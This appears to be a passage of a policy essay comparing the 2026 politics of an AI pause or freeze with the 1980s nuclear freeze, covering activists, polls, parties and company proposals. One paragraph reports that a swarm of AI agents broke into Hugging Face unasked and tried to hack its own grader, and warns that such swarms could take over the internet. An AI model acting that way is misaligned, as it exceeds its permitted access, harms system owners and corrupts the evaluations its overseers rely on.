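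The arrangement lasted about a month after the launch. In April, Humans First became a conservative group with Kremer as chair, and the left-wing coalition began to form a separate organization. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left. Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that the original plan was "a great idea" in theory, but that the left and the right worked in completely different ways.

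Pressure from other conservatives probably mattered too. The Center for AI Safety had received more than $10.5 million from a foundation rooted in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good. Investors and activists who opposed AI regulation saw that movement as left-wing and called Humans First a front for it. Some of them had influence with Trump, who tends to distrust groups friendly with Democrats. The new label did not satisfy these critics. In *Fake MAGA?*, Berrien accused Humans First of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to organize its protests.

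By Kremer's account, the two halves of Humans First separated because each side's supporters would not trust an organization tied to the other. They had not publicly disagreed about how dangerous AI was. A position can therefore have support in both parties even when activists find it hard to run a joint organization.

Humans First also asked for less than a pause. On May 18, 2026, it published a letter in which more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, urged Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Companies could keep training such models under that system. Humans First said on its website that it did not support a national data-center moratorium, though it defended the right of towns and states to protect themselves.

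Kremer still called a national day of protest for July 18 against "unchecked and unwanted" data centers, according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers* (2026). In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people turned out in heavy rain and wildfire smoke, including Democrats, Republicans and people who belonged to neither party. Most of those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name and wanted to stop one data center. Some progressives had written to the local organizer beforehand because they were worried about the group's conservative ties.

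### Divisions within both parties

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, was among the AI industry's most prominent critics in his party, but he had not called for a pause. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* reports that his main concerns were jobs and children's safety. He and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a law to track job losses from AI. When asked about the Sanders moratorium, Hawley said its sponsors were getting at "the real concern people have", but he did not endorse it.

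Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, also took a narrower approach. In March 2026 he directed state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute on two measures that would not slow AI development: training crisis counselors and creating a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps.

Republican leaders mostly wanted fewer restrictions. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to limit state regulation of AI, although the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a similar idea earlier that year, according to AllSides' *When AI Turns Politics Upside Down* (2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said he was "against any form of preventing innovation in America". But Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, paused approvals for new data centers to connect to the power grid until an audit was done. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground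 states* (2026) contrasted him with Jared Polis, Colorado's Democratic governor, who was eager for data centers.

Democrats in Congress disagreed about how much to compromise. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts drafted a bill with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, who led the House Democrats' commission on AI, rejected it as too weak, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). They were not asking for a pause either, but planned to propose their own framework by the end of the year. Meanwhile, former Obama and Biden officials started a group to develop a center-left position on AI, according to Axios' *Obama-Biden alumni launch AI policy initiative* (2026).

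Pennsylvania Democrats had a similar dispute over data centers. State Senator Katie Muth proposed a three-year moratorium, while Governor Josh Shapiro backed voluntary standards for developers. An activist writing in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dismissed those standards as half-measures.

AI safety advocates and Sanders's supporters sometimes backed opposing candidates. In a North Carolina primary in March, a super PAC led by the safety advocate Brad Carson supported Foushee, who narrowly beat Nida Allam, Sanders's choice. Some people on the labor left disliked Sanders's warnings about human extinction because they thought the industry was exaggerating what AI could do.

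Voters in the two parties were much closer together than their leaders. In a 2025 Pew Research poll, 51 percent of Democrats and 50 percent of Republicans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The question did not measure support for a halt.

### What the campaigns had won by August 2026

The clearest victories were local. By March 2026 more than 100 communities had enacted data-center moratoriums, according to Sanders's office. Developers canceled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, according to a count by the news site Heatmap that Understanding AI cites. In June more than 520 organizations asked Congress for a national moratorium, as announced in Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). The announcement highlighted mostly environmental and progressive groups, such as Greenpeace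 and Friends of the Earth.

State politics did not follow party lines neatly. Maine's legislature voted to bar permits for new data centers until November 2027. The Real News Network's *In a divided country, U.S. residents agree on one thing* calls the bill the country's first bipartisan one of its kind. Governor Janet Mills, a Democrat, vetoed it because it did not exempt a project with strong local support, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium, according to the Washington Examiner's *New York’s data center moratorium is not the answer*.

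These victories did little to restrain frontier AI. Residents worried most about water, electricity bills and the character of their towns, and a developer who lost in one place could build in another, or abroad. In an August essay for Common Dreams, a longtime progressive activist argued for a moratorium only on facilities and chips for training the largest models, but admitted that many progressives still considered AI a secondary issue.

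There were still few people whose main aim was to pause AI. Their largest American protest, in San Francisco on March 21, drew about 200 people. Its head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, had gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office the previous September to demand that the company stop releasing models if everyone else did. In January, a journalist asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause that all the other companies joined, and he answered, "I think so."

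## September to December 2026: the president rejects a slowdown and activists adopt the word freeze

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on every company building frontier AI to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His appeal went further than Hassabis's brief answer in January. Amodei wrote that progress would still seem fast, but companies would have more time to make each model safe.

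Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody had asked the agents to attack it, and they also tried to hack the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet by hijacking computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

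Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, to check whether it was keeping its safety promises. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

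Anthropic committed to admitting outside evaluators whatever its rivals did, although this would not by itself slow the company down. The other two steps might, but they depended on competitors and governments. Amodei noted that some kinds of cooperation between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

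Amodei wanted to pace AI development without halting training. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. Current models do show what can go wrong, he argued, so an extra year or two would now be valuable. This is a good argument about research, but it only partly answers the people who signed the 2023 letter, who also wanted time to write safety rules. Writing those rules takes a while however weak the models are.

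Others soon confused slowing down with stopping. On September 14, the digital rights group Fight for the Future wrote in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) that the heads of the AI companies were calling for a "pause". A politician who called for AI to slow down that fall might therefore have meant outside evaluators, a speed limit or a complete halt.

### Suspicion of the companies

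Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favorably to the essay. In an Axios analysis, *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026), Basu also counted Google's AI leadership among those calling for a slower race. An executive who believes the dangers are real has good reason to want a rule that binds everyone, because a company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

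Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and he asked why the industry should police itself. A slowdown would preserve Anthropic's lead if it limited everyone's rate of progress, but it would let competitors catch up if it capped how capable a model may be.

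Evan Greer, who directs Fight for the Future, said people should distrust the executives but believe their warnings about the danger and demand strict regulation. Basu reported that many of Trump's allies in Silicon Valley also distrusted the executives, but saw the warnings as a ploy by the biggest companies to lock in rules that suited them. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, said that if OpenAI and Anthropic thought AI was moving too fast, they could slow down without using Washington to force their competitors to do the same.

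Sacks's reply did not address Amodei's main argument for coordination, that commercial pressure pushes each company to keep up. If two companies slowed down alone, any company that kept going could take the lead. But Sacks's challenge was a fair test of how much the executives would give up for their beliefs, and in September the one step Anthropic had committed to taking alone did little to slow it down.

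### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump rejected the warnings in Ireland on September 13, the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He blamed "a lot of negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen", and added, "Whoever wins AI wins." The next day he dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

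Trump was making two separate arguments. One was that the dangers are imaginary, which would leave the United States no reason to slow down even if China did. The other was that the country with the best AI wins, which would be a reason to keep going even if the dangers are real. Amodei responded to the argument about China by saying that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. This is most plausible if China slows down too. If only companies in democratic countries hold back, their lead will shrink unless something else is slowing China.

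Trump's words gave his supporters a clear elite cue. Those with no firm view of AI risk now knew that he considered it an invention of his opponents. They could also hear executives say the danger was real, despite having a commercial reason to play it down, but many already distrusted those executives.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, mostly deferred to the White House. On September 13 he rejected calls for an emergency moratorium and agreed with Sacks that the companies did not need Congress to slow down. Johnson said he would recall the House for a vote "if we had the solution", but he warned against passing rules for something Congress didn't yet understand. He wanted to start with a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the AI companies.

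### Democrats without a common plan

Democrats agreed that AI was urgent but did not agree on what to do about it. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called a meeting of his caucus for September 15. Former president Barack Obama privately urged the party to make AI a top priority and encouraged its presidential hopefuls to develop a "very clear plan". Jon Ossoff, a Georgia senator running for reelection, asked for sweeping action and told a rally that he dreaded "the crushing weakness of our politics".

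Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, had introduced the most far-reaching bill on September 3, before Amodei's essay. It would ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI, and violators would face up to 20 years in prison. Unlike the data-center moratorium that Sanders proposed in March, this bill would restrict frontier AI development directly.

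Other Democrats asked for much less. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona senator, wanted a bipartisan committee with the power to compel testimony, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted OpenAI to open its models to federal safety reviews. Basu described the party as suspicious of the companies, frightened by their warnings and split over whether to shut everything down. In 1984, by contrast, all the major candidates for the Democratic nomination supported a nuclear freeze.

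Some Republicans departed from Trump's position. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" so that government could catch up. Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a plan to make companies test their models for catastrophic risks and report the results.

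Rogers's statement is the most interesting of these for party politics, because Hawley and Thune were asking for information rather than a slower pace. Rogers was running in a swing state and needed support from outside his party, so he may have judged that caution about AI would help him. But he was one candidate, and he did not say that the law should stop any company from training a model.

Even the modest plans were unlikely to pass. Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat, said Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed easier things that Congress had failed to do, such as passing a budget, and asked a reporter, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Basu thought federal agreement was almost unimaginable that year, and probably until early 2029, because Trump could veto any serious regulation whichever party won Congress in November.

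### What the public thought

Two weeks after Trump called AI risk a hoax, most Republicans still thought AI was developing too fast. The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent of adults held that view, with 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans agreeing. Only 8 percent of adults thought AI was developing too slowly, and about a quarter thought the pace was right.

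The partisan gap was 22 points. In the 2025 Pew poll, Democrats and Republicans had differed by only one point when asked whether they were more concerned than excited about AI. Because the questions were different, the results do not show whether the parties' voters had moved apart as their leaders did. Democrats may have been more likely all along to say that AI was moving too fast. Determining whether Trump's statements had changed anyone's mind would require responses to the same question from before and after September.

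People can also think AI is moving too fast without wanting the government to stop it. Some would be satisfied with safety tests, and others may have been thinking about their jobs or their children's schools, so the 54 percent is best read as an upper limit on the share of Republicans who might support a pause because of the pace of AI.

Democrats and Republicans agreed more about the government's goals. About eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control and protecting American workers should be extremely or very important, with similar shares in each party. Similar shares also said this of promoting innovation, which could conflict with a pause. The parties differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. Sanders's allies often talked about the environment and Trump talked constantly about competition, so both sides were emphasizing the AI issues that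 most divided voters.

Trump's unpopularity on AI had not given the Democrats a clear advantage. In an AP-NORC poll, only 31 percent of adults approved of how he was dealing with the issue. When asked which party would do a better job of handling it, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent said they could trust neither. The margin of error was 2.9 points, so the Democrats' lead could easily be chance.

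### Freeze AI Now

While Democrats in Congress were arguing over a plan, activists adopted "freeze" as their slogan. Lovely recommended the nuclear freeze as a model in The Nation on September 25. By then a nonprofit called Irreplaceable was already organizing around the word. It had launched in August, and its founders included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026).

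Irreplaceable asked people to sign a demand to "Freeze AI Now" and to walk out on Tuesday, October 20. Its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* says that experts called a nuclear freeze naive, that a million people then filled Central Park on June 12, 1982, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink." This leaves out the five years between the rally and the INF Treaty. It also says that people "walked out in 1982", although the rally was on a Saturday.

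The organizers quoted people inside the AI industry to show that the danger was real. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, had put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 percent. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, said both companies were gambling with people's lives. The organizers also quoted Amodei's call to slow down, although he had explicitly ruled out a halt. The two politicians they quoted were Sanders and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. They could have added Rogers or Steve Bannon. Because they quoted no Republicans, a conservative reader would have drawn conclusions about who had organized the event.

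Most of Irreplaceable's partners were progressive groups that had started with other causes, though a few, such as Stop the AI Race, worked mainly on AI. Irreplaceable first named 18 partners, including the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen, National Nurses United, Food & Water Watch and Schools Drop ICE. It later expanded the list to 22, adding groups such as the Campus Climate Network and New York Communities for Change, but Humans First was not on it.

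Irreplaceable also presented the freeze as a response to more than the risk of extinction, accusing AI companies of destroying jobs, harming the climate and spying on communities. This gave nurses, students and environmentalists each a reason to come. But a Republican who feared superintelligence and wanted strict immigration enforcement would have had to march beside a group called Schools Drop ICE.

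Boston-area students planned to join the walkout to call for a national freeze on AI development, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Unlike Forsberg's bilateral freeze, a national freeze would not bind the main rival, so the demand was open to Trump's argument about the race with China.

Irreplaceable organized rallies in 50 cities and college campuses, including in New York, Los Angeles and Florida, but had not yet drawn large crowds. KQED counted about two dozen protesters outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, with signs such as "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Some 200 people had marched in the same city in March. If two dozen people had turned out at each of the 50 places, the national total would have been about 1,200, though campus rallies may well have been larger.

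Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* aims for binding rules by January 1, 2030. It sets aside 2026 for building a base and 2027 for assembling a coalition of workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders. In 2028 the organization would press every politician to endorse "a say, a stake, and a slowdown", and in 2029 it would push a new president and Congress to pass a law in their first hundred days.

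The schedule sensibly puts coalition-building before elections, as Forsberg's plan did, and churches might bring in conservatives whom the October partners could not. It also avoids depending on Trump, whose term ends in January 2029. Its weakness is that it is slow compared with AI development. Rules that arrive in 2030 would come too late to address Amodei's worry about what a swarm of agents could do within a year.

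### Other demands before the election

On October 7, four weeks before the midterms, progressive groups pressed candidates on AI. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) reported on a letter in which the group Guardrails Action warned politicians that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Candidates could meet that demand without supporting a freeze.

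The following week, the conservative group Humans First published its own program, "America First AI Policy", which called for export controls and visa restrictions (Gold, 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Both measures can slow a foreign rival by keeping American technology or knowledge from it, and neither requires American companies to train their models more slowly. Humans First could therefore campaign for stronger safeguards without challenging Trump's claim that the country must win the race.

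Sanders's data-center bill had also included export controls, to press other countries to halt too. A Republican could vote for a limit on chip exports to stay ahead of China, and a Democrat could vote for the same limit to stop the AI race, but they would disagree if China offered to slow down.

The left was also divided. That October, members of the New York chapter of the Democratic Socialists of America, one of the organization's most powerful, agreed that the AI industry was bad but disagreed about why, as Capelouto explained in *How AI divided New York's democratic socialists* (2026). The disagreement matters for a freeze because someone who thinks AI may escape human control wants to stop the most capable models, while someone who thinks it makes billionaires richer may care more about who owns it.

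### The midterms

On November 3, voters in at least 44 municipalities in ten states could decide measures on data centers, according to Common Dreams' *Voters in 10 States Can Block AI Data Centers in Their Communities* (2026). The measures included bans, moratoriums and limits on energy and water use. In Maine, where Governor Mills had vetoed a statewide moratorium, at least seven towns were considering temporary freezes, and one was putting a full ban to voters, as O'Connor (2026) reported in *Here are the Maine towns weighing data center bans*.

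The local votes on data centers were the closest thing in 2026 to the nuclear freeze referendums of 1982. Their effects were more direct, because a yes vote in a Maine town could keep a data center out, while voters in 1982 were only asking the president to negotiate. But the ballot questions concerned local land, power and water, so voters could support a data-center freeze without having any opinion on frontier AI.

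Democrats won the midterms. Two days later, AI stocks fell sharply, and Reuters reported that investors worried, among other things, that the Democratic victory might slow data center construction. Voters had many reasons besides AI to turn against the president's party, and the AP-NORC poll gives little reason to think that trust in Democrats on AI decided the result.

Trump would still be president when the new Congress met, and overriding his veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted. Democrats would need many Republican votes to pass anything he opposed, which gave them a reason to work on narrow bills like Thune and Klobuchar's plan for testing and reporting. The pause that Sanders and Casar wanted had no realistic chance of becoming law before 2029 unless Trump changed his mind.

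By November Trump had softened his language. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19, the day he met Putin and Xi in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. In September he had said that the dangers were invented and that America had to win the race. He now seemed to admit some danger, and his remaining objection was mainly about China. An agreement that also bound China would answer part of that objection, but his remark about regulation suggests that he might still not accept strict rules.

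That month Amodei (2026) proposed principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily toward them. He argued that the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. He wrote that control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are willing or required to hold it back when something looks wrong. A supporter of a pause could accept all of this and still think no company yet knows how to build superintelligence safely.

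### November 30

On November 30, Semafor reported that an anti-AI group was starting a new campaign, and described campaigners as "seeking to freeze AI development". Rothman's *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement* (2026) quoted those words the next day in National Review, the magazine that had called the INF Treaty "Reagan's Suicide Pact". The article criticized the campaigners' choice of model. The comparison with the 1980s had now reached readers on both the left and the right.

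The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

Altman and Brockman's plan came closer to an AI pause than Amodei's September proposal for a speed limit, which would have let companies keep moving. Under their plan, a company that could not show adequate safeguards would have to stop at the limit, possibly for a long time. How much the plan would restrain companies depends on who judges the safeguards and how strictly. Companies that both set the limits and approved the safeguards could keep raising the limits.

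They also needed a way to measure how capable a model is. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that, on average, the model's prediction of the next word is as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower is better. Perplexity is attractive for an agreement between rivals because it is easy to calculate and compare if everyone uses the same text and method.

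On December 4, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that it would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards success. A company could use it to make a model much better at writing software or hacking without making the model better at predicting text. SALT I had a similar flaw because it counted launchers but not warheads.

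## Where the nuclear and AI cases match and where they differ

Lovely and Rothman reached opposite verdicts on the freeze partly because they were judging different things. In The Nation, Lovely was interested in how the movement grew. Forsberg's demand was simple and applied to both superpowers, and it soon brought together pacifists, retired admirals, labor unions and people who wanted a balanced budget. In National Review, Rothman treated the freeze as a bad idea, recalling that the columnist Charles Krauthammer had called it "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity". He described the people now copying it as the most dogmatic opponents of AI.

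Lovely and Rothman could both be right, because a proposal can be popular and still be bad strategy. Lovely's best-known example is weaker than he thinks. He writes that 59 percent of voters approved the freeze in 1980 in districts Reagan carried, but Berkshire County, which was part of that area, voted for Carter. The 1982 vote on Cape Cod supports his point better. The INF Treaty supports Rothman, because a freeze in 1982 would have left Reagan with no intermediate-range missiles to trade for Soviet ones.

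Other conservatives find nuclear history more useful. In *Nuclear Weapons Policy Taught Us How to Control Existential Technology*, a column for the conservative site Townhall, Maness (2026) recommended applying the lessons of nuclear policy to AI so that humans stay accountable for it. Republicans can be proud of much of that policy, including deterrence and Reagan's treaty. The word "freeze" is harder for them to accept because it recalls a campaign their party opposed.

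### Will an AI pause become a Democratic cause?

Campaigners who want support from both parties have reason to worry about this argument:

1. The nuclear freeze had support in both parties, but a Republican president opposed it, Democrats adopted it, and it became a Democratic cause.
2. An AI pause has support in both parties, a Republican president opposes it, and Democrats are adopting it.
3. An AI pause will therefore become a Democratic cause.

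The first premise is true of politicians, but the conclusion follows only if those conditions were enough to produce the result, and one case can't show that they were. The freeze also arrived after the parties' leaders had split over SALT II and the Soviet threat, so Republicans already had reasons to reject it. AI had no such history. As recently as 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 against limiting state regulation of AI. But a pause does fit an older disagreement about how much government should regulate business, which could help divide the parties over it.

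The premise is also much less true of voters than of politicians. At least half of Reagan's voters probably still favored a verifiable freeze in 1984. If an AI pause followed the same path, Republican politicians would reject it while many Republican voters kept telling pollsters they favored it.

The second premise is only partly true so far. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both signed the call to ban superintelligence, so it has support in both parties, at least among people who don't have to run for office. Trump opposes a slowdown, but less steadily than Reagan opposed the freeze. According to *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a conservative Washington Free Beacon editorial from August 2026, he moved that summer from a hands-off approach to limiting the release of powerful models because they were so good at hacking.

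The claim that Democrats are adopting a pause is the weakest part of the argument. About three-quarters of the House Democrats who voted in August 1982 supported the original freeze. The data-center moratorium had nine cosponsors when Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in the House. *Foreign cash is sabotaging America in AI race against China*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, noted with approval that two Democratic senators, Mark Warner and John Fetterman, had dismissed the moratorium as nonsense. The claim could still become true in 2028 if Democratic presidential candidates compete to support a pause, as they competed over the freeze in 1984, but they could settle on safety testing instead.

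Activists have gone further than politicians toward making an AI pause a partisan cause. The freeze campaign worked hard to avoid looking left-wing, whereas most of the partners that Irreplaceable lists are progressive groups. A Republican reading that list could conclude that "Freeze AI Now" is a Democratic cause, even though most Democrats in Congress have not endorsed it.

### Comparing the partisan gaps

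The party gaps among members of Congress in the 1980s were much larger than those among voters in 2025 and 2026. The September 2026 figures for likely voters come from *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 people taken in the days after Trump rejected a slowdown.

| Who and when | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House members, August 1982 | For the original freeze resolution | about 75% | about 15% | about 60 points |
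| House members, May 1983 | For the amended freeze resolution | 84% | 36% | 48 points |
| Adults, 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| Likely voters, September 2026 | Safety matters more than innovation in AI | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| Adults, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

We can't tell from these figures whether AI is less partisan than the freeze was. House members voted on the freeze with their leaders watching, and Congress had not voted on an AI pause by December 2026. The fairest comparison would be with what ordinary Democrats and Republicans told pollsters in 1982, but we can only roughly estimate opinion by party from the national totals of those years.

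Wording matters even between the two September 2026 polls, taken less than two weeks apart. Hardly anyone objects to putting safety first, so the gap on that question was only seven points. Saying that AI is developing too fast comes closer to criticizing the companies and the president, and the gap on that question was 22 points. Neither question included a tradeoff.

In a Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind other countries to reduce that risk (Goddard, 2026, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*). Trump's voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead. Support for the nuclear freeze dropped in the same way in 1982 when pollsters described a freeze that would leave the Soviets stronger. A poll on "pausing AI" that doesn't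 mention China will therefore probably exaggerate Republican support.

Many Republicans also had no firm opinion of Trump's record on AI. In *Trump and AI*, 77 percent of Republicans approved of his work as president, but only 40 percent approved of his AI policy, while 18 percent disapproved and 42 percent were unsure. Those who were unsure could follow Trump once they learn where he stands, or another Republican could persuade them first. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) found that many supporters of both parties were also uncommitted. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their own side would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten trusted neither.

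Voters may have less time to make up their own minds than they did in the 1980s, because politicians are more polarized. In 1982 dozens of conservative Democrats voted with Reagan on the freeze, and some liberal Republicans voted against him. Congress now has far fewer of either. If party leaders take opposite sides on a pause, most of their members will probably follow quickly, and voters will get a clearer cue than Republican voters got on the freeze.

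### Private companies and the populist right

In the 1980s, the government decided which nuclear weapons to build. A freeze was a demand on the president, so a Republican who joined the movement was opposing his own party's leader. By contrast, private companies build frontier AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites a count in which companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. A Republican can therefore campaign for a pause by attacking OpenAI, without mentioning Trump.

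Some protesters have targeted the companies this way. In March 2026, about 200 people marched through San Francisco from Anthropic's headquarters to the offices of OpenAI and xAI, according to Tech Newsday's *AI safety groups protest in San Francisco, demand development pause* (2026). They wanted all the leading labs to pause at the same time. This approach works less well when the president sides with the companies that want to keep going, as Trump did in September.

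The heads of several AI companies have asked for a slower pace. The freeze's most useful expert supporters, such as William Colby, had already left government, whereas Dario Amodei still runs a company that would have to slow down. That summer, according to the Free Beacon, thousands of AI company employees signed a letter asking Washington to support international work on ways to pace AI development. Warnings from the people building the technology are hard to dismiss as a left-wing scare, but their support lets opponents present a pause as a scheme to protect the largest companies.

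Part of the populist right already distrusts AI companies. Barthold's *Tech Progress in Weimar America* traces a widening split on the right between populists and technology investors. Bannon has posed for a photograph with Lina Khan, who enforced antitrust law under Joe Biden, and the columnist Ross Douthat has asked the investor Peter Thiel whether he is building tools for the Antichrist. Conservatives in 1982 had little such hostility toward missile manufacturers.

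This distrust had begun to affect elections by the summer of 2026. Axios (2026) reported in August that candidates in both parties were hurrying to distance themselves from data centers that their leaders had courted for years. Prominent figures in Make America Healthy Again, a movement allied with Trump, told him that data centers should not become an excuse for burning more coal. *The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) describes a meeting in Virginia where nearly 200 activists from both parties gathered to oppose the facilities. But people who worry about coal smoke may accept a data center that runs on nuclear power, so these allies could leave a campaign against frontier AI once they get what they want.

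AI also affects daily life in ways nuclear weapons never did. The freeze promised to save the government money, whereas a pause would save it little and would cost investors, builders and AI companies a great deal. If development of more capable models stopped, people could keep using the tools they already have, but they would give up improvements they might want, such as better medical research.

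Some people who worry about AI fear losing their jobs, while the nuclear freeze had no comparable group of supporters whose own pay was at risk. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing work, and he pictured self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Most Republicans and most Democrats want the government to protect workers from AI. But wage insurance or a limit on self-driving trucks might satisfy Theusch, and neither would slow the training of frontier models.

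### The return of the foreign-influence charge

Critics have accused AI campaigners of being under foreign influence, as Reagan's officials once accused the freeze movement. The Bitcoin Policy Institute (2026) alleged in May that Chinese state media, a foreign-linked activist network and money from foreign billionaires were behind the campaign against AI. In September, Owen wrote in the Heritage Foundation's *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* (2026) that actors linked to the Chinese Communist Party had amplified American opponents of data centers, and that House Republicans had begun inquiries. A Washington Examiner opinion article made the charge more bluntly in its title, *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work*.

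Chinese promotion of the campaign would not show that China started or runs it. The FBI drew the same distinction about Moscow and the freeze in the 1980s. The residents who fill zoning meetings today have obvious reasons of their own to object. The Examiner article cited a count of 142 activist groups in 24 states, which had helped block or delay $64 billion in projects over two years. Beijing would have difficulty directing so many local disputes.

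The charge is still stronger against a data-center moratorium than it was against the nuclear freeze, which would have bound the Soviet Union too. Local governments in China subsidize electricity for data centers, so China would gain if only the United States stopped building them. An AI pause that also bound China would largely answer the charge, and the Bitcoin Policy Institute itself acknowledges that the two countries may one day have to negotiate over AI safety.

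### Could a Republican president limit AI anyway?

Campaigners can take some comfort from what Reagan did after the freeze became a Democratic cause:

1. Democrats had adopted the freeze by 1984, and Reagan still agreed in 1987 to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles.
2. A Republican president could deal with AI in the same way, by rejecting the activists' demand and agreeing to limits of his own.
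3. Party coding therefore need not stop a Republican president from limiting AI.

The conclusion is only that this could happen. The first premise is a matter of record. The second depends on whether a president can find a policy that differs from an AI pause as much as arms reductions differed from a nuclear freeze.

Reagan could go further than the freeze movement by proposing to get rid of weapons. AI offers no close equivalent. A president could order a company to withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the files needed to run it. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models only one generation behind the best were free to download, and that stopping their spread would be nearly impossible.

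A Republican president could still choose other limits and give them his own name. He could require companies to get government approval before releasing powerful models, as Bannon and other Trump loyalists have already asked. Klyman and Piliero suggest several agreements with China. The two countries could promise to limit the use of AI in influence operations, much as Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged in 2015 not to steal intellectual property through hacking. They could tell each other before starting large training runs, as American and Soviet ships had to give notice of dangerous maneuvers. They could also share safety technology, as the United States decided to do with Moscow for the electronic locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

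These measures would make AI somewhat safer without slowing it much. An AI equivalent of the INF Treaty might therefore disappoint people who want a pause even more than the real treaty disappointed supporters of the freeze, since the real one did eliminate some missiles.

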